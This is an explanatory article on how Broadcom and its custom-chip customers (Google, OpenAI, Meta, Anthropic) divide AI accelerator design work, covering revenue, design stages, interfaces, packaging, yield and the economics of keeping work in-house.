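# How Broadcom and Its Customers Divide the Work of Designing AI Chips

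## What Broadcom sells and who buys it

Broadcom is an American company based in Palo Alto, California, that sells semiconductors and business software. A fast-growing part of its semiconductor business is helping very large users of artificial intelligence make their own processors. These processors are AI accelerators, chips specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks. Broadcom calls an accelerator designed for one customer's workloads an XPU. Examples include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), OpenAI's Jalapeño and the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). Usually the customer decides what the chip computes, and Broadcom turns that plan into a product that a factory can make in large numbers.

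The contracts are mostly secret. Public information comes from a few securities filings and many more statements by executives, who have a commercial interest in what they say. Analysts estimate the rest with their own calculations.

The sums are large. Broadcom (2026) reported $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026, more than three times the figure of a year earlier, out of total revenue of $29.6 billion. The release does not separate accelerators from networking chips. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, did that on a call with investors on September 2: XPUs brought in 73% of AI revenue, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. That gives

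$16.7 billion × 0.73 ≈ $12.2 billion

from XPUs in three months. Tan counted six XPU customers, so six companies accounted for about 41% of Broadcom's entire revenue. The remaining $4.5 billion came from AI networking, mainly the switch chips and optical parts that connect accelerators to one another, and Broadcom sells its switches to companies that use no XPUs as well.

The $12.2 billion is the price of delivered hardware, not a fee for design work. It includes the memory inside each package, which is a growing part of the cost and reduces Broadcom's margins. Some customers order whole racks. Broadcom forecast AI revenue of $21.7 billion for the following quarter and plans to report the actual figure on December 9, 2026.

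### Why a company wants its own accelerator

A company that needs AI chips can buy graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, which designs each generation for a whole market. These GPUs run almost any kind of AI work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) reports that Nvidia's flagship Rubin GPUs handle both training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which a finished model responds to queries, while Jalapeño handles only inference. A company that buys Nvidia's GPUs only to run inference therefore pays for flexibility it won't use.

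A less visible kind of waste occurs when a chip's arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. When a language model produces text, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) have to move repeatedly from memory to those units, which have to wait if the memory is too slow. If a chip could do 100 calculations in some interval but a particular model keeps it busy with only 40, the owner has still paid for the silicon that could have done the other 60. OpenAI (2026) said Jalapeño's architecture addresses this problem by reducing data movement and balancing computing, memory and networking, so that actual use comes closer to the theoretical peak. Striking that balance requires knowing which models the chip will run, and OpenAI knows more about its own models than Nvidia does.

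A data center's fixed supply of power adds to the case. Tan told analysts that land, power and buildings determine when new computing capacity comes into use. If a company cannot get more power at a site, it can get more work out of the site only by using chips that do more per watt.

Customers also have commercial reasons to design their own chips. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) listed OpenAI's as more capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia. Meta (2026) described a "portfolio approach" in which it matches accelerators to workloads by performance and total cost of ownership, meaning the purchase price plus the cost of running the chip over its life. Under this approach, Meta uses MTIA alongside other companies' chips, for the jobs MTIA suits, such as ranking and recommending content.

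How much a custom chip saves is harder to establish. Tan claimed that XPUs do the same work at half the cost of a GPU or less, and that Jalapeño outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell on inference. But Tan's company sells XPUs, and Grace Blackwell is the generation before Rubin. OpenAI based its June claim of much better performance per watt on early laboratory tests. Two months later it presented benchmark results at Hot Chips, an industry conference, and these drew attention, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Even if OpenAI gains a large advantage, a small buyer would not get the same benefit, because designing a chip costs roughly the same whether the factory makes a thousand copies or a million. This largely explains why Broadcom has only six XPU customers.

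Nvidia's customers get a tested GPU and mature software. A company that opts for its own custom chip has to supply an architecture, which is the plan of the chip's computing units, memories, connections and instructions. It also needs software to run models on that architecture, including kernels, the small programs that carry out the heaviest calculations.

A customer can buy most of the rest, including SerDes (serializer/deserializer circuits, which send data between chips at high speed over a few wires), high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in one package), manufacturing, circuit boards, racks and network switches. For Jalapeño, OpenAI got the silicon implementation and networking from Broadcom, and the boards and rack systems from Celestica, an electronics manufacturer. Tan pointed out that AI servers also need ordinary system memory, which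 Broadcom does not necessarily supply and customers have to secure themselves.

### Three ways to obtain a chip

A chip project starts with the architecture. Engineers then write the logic as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's digital circuits but not their placement. In physical design, they turn that code into a layout of placed and wired transistors that meets limits on speed, power and area. Tape-out is the release of the finished layout to the factory. A foundry, a company such as TSMC that manufactures chips designed by others, makes the silicon. Advanced packaging joins the pieces of silicon and the memory stacks into one component, and testing removes the faulty ones. OpenAI said its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and TechInsights identified the manufacturing process as TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

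Who does all this depends on how the company chooses to buy.

A company that needs AI chips can buy a finished standard chip, such as an Nvidia GPU. The vendor makes every decision, from architecture to testing, and sells the same product to all its customers. The buyer decides how many to order and waits for delivery when supply is short.

A customer can design a chip with Broadcom by supplying the architecture and some or all of the logic. Broadcom does the physical design, contributes circuits it has already developed, such as SerDes, deals with the foundry, and delivers packaged and tested chips. The customer gets a chip that suits its workloads without hiring the staff of a complete semiconductor company.

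The customer can instead use customer-owned tooling (COT), which means it runs the physical design itself and deals directly with the foundry rather than through a company like Broadcom. It may still license individual circuits from suppliers. If the silicon comes back with a fault, the customer has to find it and pay to fix it.

The partners describe Broadcom's share of the work differently. OpenAI wrote that it designed Jalapeño "from scratch" and that its partners helped to "industrialize" it, while Tan spoke of co-developing a chip on the September call. Meta gave Broadcom a role in chip design, packaging and networking, and described the partnership as built on Broadcom's XPU platform. Each company has reason to choose its words carefully, since OpenAI wants credit for an architecture and Broadcom wants investors to see its role as hard to replace.

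### The named customers and their plans

Tan discussed four of the six XPU customers by name in September and gave most of their plans in gigawatts. Companies measure AI hardware orders by the electrical power needed to run the hardware rather than by the number of chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This keeps orders comparable when one generation of chips draws more power than the last. The table gives the plans as Tan stated them.

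| Customer | Chip | Status on September 2, 2026 | Planned deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU v7 (Ironwood) and TPU 8i | Ironwood shipping in high volume; production shipments of 8i under way | No gigawatt figure; "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year for several years |
| Anthropic | Google's TPUs: Ironwood, then 8i | Ironwood shipping in high volume | 1 GW in 2026, 5 GW in 2027, a further 10 GW in 2028 |
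| OpenAI | Jalapeño and its successor | Jalapeño shipping; successor close to tape-out; third generation in development | 1.3 GW in 2027, over 5 GW in 2028 |
| Meta | MTIA, three generations by the end of 2027 | Production shipments expected in the quarter to November 1, 2026 | 3 GW through 2028 |

These are plans, and some are firmer than others. In April, Meta announced a commitment of more than 1 gigawatt as the first phase of a larger rollout. Tan's 3 gigawatts is what Broadcom has in "line of sight", which is well short of a signed order. RTTNews' *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom To Co-Develop AI Accelerator Systems* reported that OpenAI's original agreement with Broadcom covered 10 gigawatts, with deployment to finish by the end of 2029. The figures in the table add up to a little over 6 gigawatts by the end of 2028, so OpenAI would have to deploy well over 3 more in 2029.

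Broadcom's revenue forecast suggests that it does not expect all the planned capacity to arrive on time. Tan projected AI revenue from all customers, including networking, of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, or $345 billion over the two years. Tan also put Broadcom's sales at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans for 2027 and 2028 come to about 21 gigawatts. Even at $20 billion per gigawatt, those two customers would bring in more than $420 billion, well above the forecast for all customers.

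Tan had already given part of the explanation in answer to Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, who had added up the plans and got roughly 30 gigawatts for the two years. Tan accepted that figure as a measure of demand, but said the revenue forecast assumed somewhat less because chips are of no use until a data center is ready for them. He also welcomed Rasgon's estimated price of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt as proof of how cheap XPUs are, but that price and the higher one cannot both be right. The forecast covers nearly all of the 30 gigawatts at Rasgon's price, but between about 12 and 17 at the higher price. The gigawatt column is best read as what customers would like to install if buildings, power and parts are all available.

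### Google's chips and Anthropic's order

Google has worked with XPUs the longest. Tan said it started ten years ago, compared with about three for Meta and two or three for OpenAI. Google and Broadcom have since developed several generations of the TPU. TPU 8i, which Broadcom began shipping in production volumes in the summer of 2026, has more memory and bandwidth than Ironwood, the seventh generation. Both are optimized for inference. Google is also developing another eighth-generation version with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, so it does not depend on Broadcom for every TPU.

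Broadcom and Google extended their relationship in April 2026 through two agreements, which Broadcom disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice of a significant event to the American securities regulator. Under a Long Term Agreement, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of Google's custom TPUs. Under a Supply Assurance Agreement, it will supply networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031".

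Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) and much of the other coverage applied the 2031 date to the chips as well. The filing's wording attaches the date more naturally to the networking parts, and there is no separate end date for the TPU agreement. The filing also contains no promise that Broadcom will be Google's only supplier. The companies did not disclose financial terms, so Tan's "multi-tens of billions of dollars" a year is the closest thing to a public figure for the TPU agreement's value.

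In the same filing, Broadcom also disclosed that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would gain access through Broadcom to about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity based on next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027. Broadcom added that how much Anthropic uses depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success". Five months later, Tan spoke of 5 gigawatts in 2027 alone and expected Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest XPU customer that year.

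Under the deal, Anthropic gets Google-designed TPUs through Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware. This stretches the idea of an XPU as a chip for one customer's workloads, because Google chose the architecture and Anthropic, a competitor, will run its models on the chips. Anthropic's position is in some ways closer to that of a company buying GPUs, because it chooses among chips that others have designed. When it announced the deal, Anthropic (2026) said that it trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, and matches each workload to the chip that suits it best.

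"Customer" is also a loose word because Anthropic, which will be Broadcom's biggest XPU customer in 2027, will rent computing capacity and run its models on Google's architecture. Anthropic's IPO prospectus includes a $125.2 billion commitment for a five-year lease of TPU capacity, with Broadcom also acting as a lender, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic will rent the capacity from outside partners, who will find the sites and power and manage the data centers.

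## Who does each step from specification to finished chip

Jalapeño is unusually well documented for an XPU because OpenAI presented its design at Hot Chips in August 2026 and let outside analysts watch it run in the lab. The table shows the usual division of work for this kind of chip. The division varies by project, most of all in who writes the RTL.

| Step | Who normally does it | What passes to the other side | How a fault shows |
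|---|---|---|---|
| Workload analysis and architecture | Customer | Specification of computing units, memory, links and power | Computing units sit idle |
| RTL and verification | Customer for its computing units, Broadcom for the blocks it supplies | Code and test results | Wrong results in simulation, or later a respin |
| Ready-made circuit blocks | Broadcom | Models of the blocks for simulation | Poor signal quality, slow memory |
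| Physical design | Broadcom | Reports on speed, area and power | Missed timing, excess heat |
| Package design | Broadcom, with the foundry | Limits on size, heat and memory stacks | Warping, broken connections |
| Tape-out | Broadcom | Finished layout, to the foundry | Errors that now need new masks |
| Production | Foundry | Wafers, to Broadcom | Low yield |
| Test and delivery | Broadcom, then the rack maker | Packaged chips, then racks | Failures under heat or load |

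### Architecture and RTL

The customer begins by measuring its own software. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes the two main phases in which a language model handles a request. In prefill, the model processes the prompt, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the speed depends more on how fast memory delivers data.

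OpenAI chose one chip design for both phases over a separate group of chips for each, because the balance between the phases keeps shifting and chips in one group would sit idle while requests queued for the other, according to SemiAnalysis's *OpenAI Jalapeño: Better Than Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). The chip has 64 core slices, each with its own slice of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Most of the data a core needs can then stay close to it.

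If the customer gets this step wrong, Broadcom can't fix it later. The chip could pass every factory test and still spend much of its time waiting for data from memory. OpenAI uses a simulator to predict performance, and SemiAnalysis reported that the simulator's predictions come within 5% of the performance measured on hardware.

Manufacturing limits also shape the architecture. The most advanced lithography machines can print a die of at most 858 square millimeters in one exposure. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimated from photographs that Jalapeño's compute die is about 840 square millimeters, or 98% of the limit. OpenAI had almost no room for more computing units unless it added a second compute die.

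Next, engineers write the RTL, and verification engineers simulate it to check that it gives the right results. Fixing a mistake found at this stage takes an edit and another round of tests. Axios reported that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed knowledge of connectivity and other areas, which fits the usual division of work.

The customer keeps revising the logic after physical design work begins. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a loop that joined workload simulation, RTL, verification and physical design. If a block turned out to be too big or too slow in a trial layout, the designers would change the code and test it again. OpenAI made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze, when the logic became final. Because Broadcom did the implementation, both companies had to take part in the loop.

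### SerDes and HBM interfaces

Inside a chip, data moves in parallel over many wires at moderate speed, but a cable between chips has room for far fewer wires. A serializer therefore sends the parallel bits one after another, very fast, over a single pair of wires, and a deserializer at the far end restores the parallel form.

Jalapeño's links run at 200 gigabits per second, and each chip has 24 of them for the other accelerators in its rack:

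24 × 200 Gb/s = 4,800 Gb/s = 600 GB/s

Links this fast normally use four voltage levels, so each pulse carries two bits, but they still send about 100 billion pulses a second. Each pulse lasts 10 picoseconds, and the signal travels roughly 2 millimeters along the wire in that time, so a one-meter cable holds about 500 pulses at once. Copper weakens the fastest-changing parts of a signal the most, which smears each pulse into the next. The receiver has to amplify what arrives, cancel the smearing and recover the timing from the signal itself.

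Poor signal quality causes bit errors. The link then has to correct or resend data, or run more slowly, and a large group of accelerators may have to wait for one bad connection. SemiAnalysis counted 6,144 pairs of copper wires for the local network in one Jalapeño rack, and these errors could occur on any of them.

HBM takes the opposite approach, with far more wires that each run more slowly. The HBM4 standard gives every memory stack 2,048 data connections. Jalapeño has six stacks, and each connection carries about 10 gigabits per second:

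6 × 2,048 × 10 Gb/s ÷ 8 ≈ 15,400 GB/s

This matches the 15.4 terabytes per second that OpenAI published. Because there are so many wires, they have to be very short, so the memory stacks sit right beside the processor. The interface on the processor has to keep the signals aligned even though heat and small manufacturing differences make some arrive earlier than others. If the interface is poor, the memory has to run below its rated speed and the customer pays for bandwidth it can't use.

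Digital logic moves to a new manufacturing process fairly easily, because RTL describes only ones and zeros and software can rebuild the logic from the new process's standard components. SerDes and HBM interfaces are partly analog, so they depend on exact voltages and currents. A new process changes transistor gain, wire resistance and electrical noise, so an amplifier that worked well on the old process may fail on the new one.

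Engineers therefore have to redesign these circuits for each process, make a test chip and measure it across a range of temperatures and voltages. Broadcom can do this before a customer's project starts and spread the cost over several customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom delivers chips faster than others partly by reusing logic across custom designs.

Jalapeño's SerDes circuits sit on an input/output chiplet, a small die separate from the compute die. SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC makes this chiplet on its N3E process and the compute die on N3P, a later variant in the same 3-nanometer family. The separation should let OpenAI revise the compute die without redesigning the SerDes circuits.

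### Physical design

Broadcom's engineers produce the layout by deciding where the large blocks go, placing the individual logic cells, distributing the clock signal that synchronizes them, and routing the wires. Software does most of the placing and routing, but engineers guide it and rerun it many times because fixing a problem in one part of the chip often creates another elsewhere.

The clock speed determines how long a signal has to get from one storage element through the logic to the next. Jalapeño ran at 1.70 gigahertz in the laboratory, which allows about 588 picoseconds. OpenAI told the Hot Chips audience that it planned to raise the clock to as much as 1.80 gigahertz, according to Tom's Hardware. At that speed the limit would be about 556 picoseconds, so a path that takes 570 would no longer be fast enough.

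Broadcom can fix a slow path by moving the path's cells closer together or by using faster transistors, which leak more current and give off more heat. If neither is enough, the customer may have to change the RTL to split the calculation over two clock cycles. Once the chip has been made, the cheapest remedy is to run all of it at a lower clock speed.

Even when a layout meets its timing, a busy block can overheat while the chip's average temperature is acceptable. The layout must also deliver current to billions of transistors without the voltage sagging. OpenAI rates Jalapeño at 700 watts and measured no more than 550 in sustained use on the workloads it tested. It said its engineering samples ran at the target frequency and power, and told Axios that their thermal performance was better than expected. These are OpenAI's own statements about early samples. Chips vary more in large production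 runs, and some will be slower or hotter.

### Packaging

The photographs that Tom's Hardware examined show one large compute die, six HBM stacks, a smaller chiplet that probably handles input and output, and two blank pieces of silicon that only add mechanical support. SemiAnalysis identified the packaging as CoWoS, TSMC's form of 2.5D packaging. CoWoS places dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate, which spreads the connections far enough apart to attach to a circuit board.

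The materials in a package expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can warp the package and break some of its connections. One bad piece can also ruin the rest, so manufacturers test the pieces before assembly. Jalapeño's package has eight working pieces. If each had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 92% of packages would work (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92), and most of the failures would also waste good memory.

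A design too large for one lithography exposure needs several dies, and sending signals between side-by-side dies takes time and power. In December 2024, Broadcom announced 3.5D XDSiP (eXtreme Dimension System in Package), a packaging platform it developed for such designs. A die has a face, which carries the transistors and most of the wiring, and a back of plain silicon. When a manufacturer stacks one die's face on another's back, signals have to pass through the silicon in vertical channels. XDSiP instead bonds the two faces directly, copper to copper.

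Broadcom claimed that face-to-face stacking gives seven times as many signal connections in the same area as face-to-back stacking, and that the connections use a tenth of the power of those between side-by-side dies. The stacked dies then go next to HBM on an interposer, and this mix of 3D stacking and 2.5D placement gives the platform its name. One package can hold more than 6,000 square millimeters of silicon, equal to about seven dies of the maximum size, along with up to 12 HBM stacks.

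Face-to-face stacking ties the customer's decisions more closely to Broadcom's. The copper pads on the two dies have to line up, and heat from one die has to escape through the other. The companies therefore need to agree on how to divide the architecture into dies before the customer writes much RTL. OpenAI avoided this problem on its first chip by using a single compute die.

### Tape-out and Jalapeño's nine months

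At tape-out, Broadcom sends the layout to TSMC, which makes the masks that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Any later change to the silicon requires new masks and takes months.

SemiAnalysis put Jalapeño's development at about 16 months, while OpenAI and Broadcom announced nine. The two counts start at different points. SemiAnalysis counted from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. According to ServeTheHome, the nine months began with the first RTL, in about February 2025. OpenAI had settled on an architecture concept in late 2024. The first seven months of SemiAnalysis's count therefore went on hiring, workload analysis and architecture.

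The longer figure, sixteen months, is the better one to compare with other projects. Tom's Hardware put the usual time to design such a chip from scratch, including the architecture, at one and a half to two years. Sixteen months is fast for a new team, but not half the usual time. OpenAI also advertised nine months "from design to production", which is wrong by either count because production comes after tape-out.

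OpenAI credits its own models with part of the project's speed. At Hot Chips it reported that AI had helped shrink the matrix engine, the block that does most of the arithmetic, by 10%. In Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, OpenAI's president said the models took weeks off the schedule and found about twenty improvements that would have needed another month. Broadcom's ready-made circuits probably saved more time.

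The first silicon, version A0, worked well enough for OpenAI to run large models on it. By late August 2026 a second version, B0, was already in the factory, and SemiAnalysis expected it to deliver roughly 25% more performance per watt. B0 also has better tracing, so engineers can see more of what the chip is doing as it runs. B0 may be an improvement rather than a respin in the strict sense, since OpenAI has not reported a fault in A0 that forced the change. Tan, whose company sells the service, claimed in September that Broadcom gets from product definition to production without respins, but he was talking about Google's TPUs.

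### Production, testing and delivery

The main risk in production is low yield, meaning that too few of the dies on a wafer work. Large dies suffer most because each one is more likely to contain a defect. A standard estimate of how many 840-square-millimeter dies fit on a wafer 300 millimeters across is

π × 300² ÷ (4 × 840) − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 840) ≈ 84 − 23 = 61

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the wafer's edge. If defects occur at random with a density of 0.1 per square centimeter (a figure chosen for illustration), the share of perfect dies is e^(−8.4 × 0.1), or 43%. That leaves about 26 perfect dies per wafer.

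Designers can make many defective chips usable by including spare parts and switching off the faulty ones. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built this technique, called yield harvesting, into Jalapeño's cores and channels. The customer's architecture therefore affects how many usable chips come from Broadcom's wafers.

The effect is large at the volumes OpenAI wants. A Jalapeño rack and its companion rack of ordinary processors together hold 128 accelerators and draw about 160 kilowatts. The 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 would need about a million accelerators, or somewhat fewer once cooling is counted. That would take 17,000 wafers if every die worked and about 40,000 if only 43% did.

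Testing starts on the wafer, so that defective dies are not packaged, and continues after assembly. The finished design also has to pass production qualification, in which engineers check that chips from normal manufacturing survive long use, heat and changes in voltage. On August 25, OpenAI said that qualification was still under way and that it planned to begin deployment by the end of the year.

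Tan said that Broadcom shipped Jalapeño in the quarter to August 2, but SemiAnalysis reported in late August that OpenAI had only engineering samples and that most production would come at the end of 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, which cited The Information, OpenAI had wanted to roll out the chip in the second quarter of 2026, but the date had already slipped to the third quarter at the earliest because Broadcom could not deliver as much as OpenAI wanted so soon.

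Each tray holds eight packaged chips, and 16 of these trays fill a rack that OpenAI designed with Celestica. The rack's switch trays contain Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chips. Some faults appear only at this stage, when thousands of links and a cooling system have to work together. OpenAI planned to gather reliability data with its data center partners through January 2027.

### Who buys the wafers and the memory

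Broadcom almost certainly orders the wafers for most of its XPUs. Tan told investors that Broadcom had "secured the supply" to meet its AI revenue forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028, and the company held $4.5 billion of inventory at the beginning of August. TSMC therefore deals with Broadcom, and OpenAI's supply depends on Broadcom's priority among TSMC's customers.

That supply has tightened. In December 2025, Broadcom saw no clear bottleneck in TSMC's most advanced processes, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and planned a plant in Singapore to do some advanced packaging itself. By September 2026, StatementDog said advanced wafers, substrates and HBM could limit shipments. Tan expects the Singapore plant to ease the substrate shortage in fiscal 2027.

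The evidence on whether Broadcom supplies memory appears to conflict. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reported that Broadcom does not supply memory to customers. On the same earnings call, finance chief Amie Thuener blamed XPUs "with their increasing memory content" for a fall in gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods). Memory that customers bought themselves would not add to Broadcom's costs.

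Tan was most likely talking about the servers' ordinary memory, and Thuener about the HBM inside the package that Broadcom sells. Thuener's explanation makes sense if Broadcom buys HBM and resells it at a low markup. Suppose Broadcom sells a chip for $100 that costs it $30 to make, a gross margin of 70%. If it adds $40 of HBM and charges the customer $40 for it, its profit is still $70, but revenue rises to $140 and the margin falls to 50%.

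This doesn't show who chooses the memory supplier or negotiates the price, and a customer as large as OpenAI may do some of both. SemiAnalysis thinks Jalapeño's HBM4 probably comes from Samsung. A shortage of either HBM or ordinary memory can delay a rack. Jalapeño's 128 accelerators carry about 27 terabytes of HBM, and the 16 host trays beside them need about 24 terabytes of ordinary memory.

### Where the TPU differs

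Broadcom plays a similar part in Google's TPUs. Tan said the company contributes SerDes, chip-to-chip connections, the integration of HBM and on-chip memory, and advanced packaging. TechInsights places Jalapeño's arithmetic units in the same broad family as the TPU's. Both hold a model's weights in place while the input data streams past them.

The networks differ more. Every connection between Jalapeño chips in a rack passes through a Broadcom switch. Google designed the interconnect that links each Ironwood TPU directly to its neighbors, a part of the system that OpenAI buys from Broadcom. Google also has MediaTek as a second partner, whereas OpenAI has named only Broadcom for Jalapeño's silicon.

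## Choosing which work to keep and which to hand over

With each new chip, a customer can decide again how much of the work to hand over. The table lists four options, starting with the one that leaves the customer the least work.

| Option | What it saves | Staff and licenses needed | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom does the whole implementation | Years of hiring and circuit development | Architects, RTL and software engineers | Dependence on one supplier's prices and schedule |
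| Several suppliers share the generations or parts | Some of the markup, and better terms from each supplier | The same, plus engineers to coordinate the suppliers | One supplier's delay can hold up another |
| Customer licenses circuit blocks and does the physical design, while a supplier handles manufacturing | The supplier's charge for layout | A layout team, design software, licenses for SerDes and HBM interfaces | Layout faults become the customer's problem |
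| Full customer-owned tooling | The supplier's whole margin | All of the above, plus packaging, testing and purchasing teams | The customer bears the cost of respins, low yield and shortages |

A company with no chip team has good reason to give Broadcom everything. OpenAI would have needed far longer than 16 months if it had also developed its own SerDes. But a customer that can't go elsewhere is in a weak position to negotiate the price.

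An alternative supplier can strengthen that position before it delivers anything. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimated in *TPUv7* that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips without deploying any TPUs, because Nvidia knew OpenAI could switch. The same pressure should work on Broadcom, though perhaps less strongly.

A customer with two suppliers is more likely to get a chip on time if each supplier makes a separate chip than if each makes half of the same one. Suppose each supplier independently has an 80% chance of finishing on time. If they make separate chips, the chance that at least one is on time is 96%. If they share one chip, both have to finish on time, and the chance is 64%. Separate chips cost more, however, because the customer pays for two designs and two sets of masks, and its software has to run on both.

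A customer that does physical design in-house can get layout software and ready-made SerDes and HBM interfaces from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. It has to license interfaces that suit its manufacturing process and check that they work alongside its own logic. It also needs a large layout team, which is busiest in the months before tape-out. A company that makes one chip every two years would pay many of these engineers even when it had no layout work for them. Meta, which has three generations of MTIA due by the end of 2027, could keep them busy.

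Buying a chip startup is a quick way to get such a team. *When Broadcom’s Customers Start Buying Chip Startups* cites Rivos and SambaNova as examples of companies with the right design talent. The buyer would still need a foundry, and with full customer-owned tooling it would have to negotiate for wafers, memory and packaging itself. Nvidia works this way, but it sells enough chips to spread the cost.

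### Broadcom's margin and the customer's saving

Broadcom's profit may indicate how much a customer could save by leaving. On the September call, Thuener first said the semiconductor business had a gross margin of about 76% in the quarter that ended August 2, then corrected it to about 67%, according to StatementDog. The corrected figure matches the sum of two other figures from the call, an operating margin of 61% and operating expenses of 6% of revenue.

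That margin is an average over everything the business sells. About a fifth of its revenue comes from products unrelated to AI, and much of the rest comes from networking chips. XPUs probably have a lower margin than the average, since Thuener said their memory content was pulling down Broadcom's overall margin. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) estimated that Broadcom adds 15% to 20% to the price of the HBM it buys for customers. That markup gives a gross margin of only 13% to 17% on the memory.

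A customer that left Broadcom would also take on costs that gross margin leaves out. Broadcom's semiconductor business had $1.2 billion of operating expenses in the quarter, mostly for research and development, on $20.8 billion of revenue. A customer with a single family of chips would repeat some of that work and spread the cost over far fewer sales. It would also pay license fees that include other companies' profits, and it might pay more than Broadcom does for each wafer.

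Rasgon's estimate of $11 billion to $12 billion of Broadcom revenue per gigawatt comes from dividing the two-year AI revenue forecast by the planned capacity:

$345 billion ÷ 30 GW = $11.5 billion per GW

The result is too low if some of that capacity comes late. Even a correct figure would measure what customers pay Broadcom, and much of that money is for wafers, memory and switches they would still have to buy if they left.

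Rasgon contrasted the estimate with a competitor's figure of about $40 billion. The gap between the two isn't a saving either, because the figures may cover different equipment. Nvidia, for example, also sells the processors, switches and cables around its GPUs.

A customer gets much of the saving over Nvidia while still using Broadcom. Patel and colleagues wrote that Google pays Broadcom "a hefty margin", but estimated that an Ironwood chip's total cost of ownership was about 44% below that of Nvidia's GB200. Any further saving from taking the remaining work in-house would have to come out of that lower cost.

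### A worked example

The company in this example and all its figures are invented. It spends $10 billion a year on XPUs and is considering doing the physical design and purchasing itself. The move pays if

aV > F + pL

Here V is yearly spending, a is the share of it that the company would save, and F is the yearly cost of doing the work. The added chance of a serious delay is p, and L is what such a delay would cost. The company expects to save 15%, to spend $0.6 billion a year on engineers, software and licenses, and to lose $6 billion if the chip is seriously late:

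0.15 × $10 billion = $1.5 billion saved

$1.5 billion − $0.6 billion = $0.9 billion left to cover the risk

$0.9 billion ÷ $6 billion = 15%

Taking the work in-house is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a serious delay by less than 15 percentage points. If the saving were 10% instead of 15%, the limit would fall to about 7 points. At 6%, the saving would only just cover the cost of the work, so any increase in the risk of delay would lead to an expected loss.

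A late chip could cause a $6 billion loss if Tan's revenue estimate is right. He told analysts that an AI lab could earn $30 billion of revenue a year from each gigawatt. At Rasgon's price, $10 billion buys nearly 0.9 gigawatts, so a three-month delay would postpone about $6.5 billion of revenue. The actual loss would be smaller if the company could rent other chips in the meantime, and Tan has an interest in making computing capacity sound valuable.

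Larger companies have a limited advantage. If spending triples to $30 billion while the cost of the work stays the same, the company has $3.9 billion a year to cover the risk. But a delay would hold up three times as much hardware and might cost $18 billion. The limit therefore rises only to about 22 points, and it never goes above 25 however much the company spends.

A company can estimate its spending and the cost of engineers fairly well. The added chance of delay is much harder to judge, because few companies have tried both ways of working and none has published a fair comparison.

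### Google's two suppliers

The eighth generation of Google's TPU is the closest thing to a public test. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* introduced TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. In September, Tan told investors that Broadcom was shipping 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, "which in fact was initiated earlier".

Several press reports reversed the suppliers. Heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* linked 8t to Broadcom and 8i to MediaTek. Wccftech's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* did the same and gave the code names Sunfish for Broadcom's chip and Zebrafish for MediaTek's. Counterpoint agreed that Zebrafish was MediaTek's chip, but identified it as 8t.

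The memory sizes help to settle the question. BestHub's *Why Google’s Split 8th‑Gen TPU Could Out‑Earn General‑Purpose GPUs* gives Zebrafish six stacks of HBM and Sunfish eight. Heise lists 216 gigabytes for 8t and 288 for 8i:

216 GB ÷ 6 = 36 GB per stack

288 GB ÷ 8 = 36 GB per stack

Both results match a standard 12-layer stack of HBM3e, the memory that both chips use. Bandwidth per stack is also nearly equal, at about 1,088 and 1,075 gigabytes per second. If the stack counts were swapped, 8i would need more than 1,400 gigabytes per second from each stack, which is beyond normal HBM3e.

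Zebrafish is therefore almost certainly 8t. BestHub is a weak source and also got the product names wrong, but its stack counts fit Google's chips only if Zebrafish is 8t. The press reports probably had the code names right and mixed up the products. Tan is unlikely to be wrong about which chip Broadcom ships, and a transcription error is unlikely because Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes his remark in the same words.

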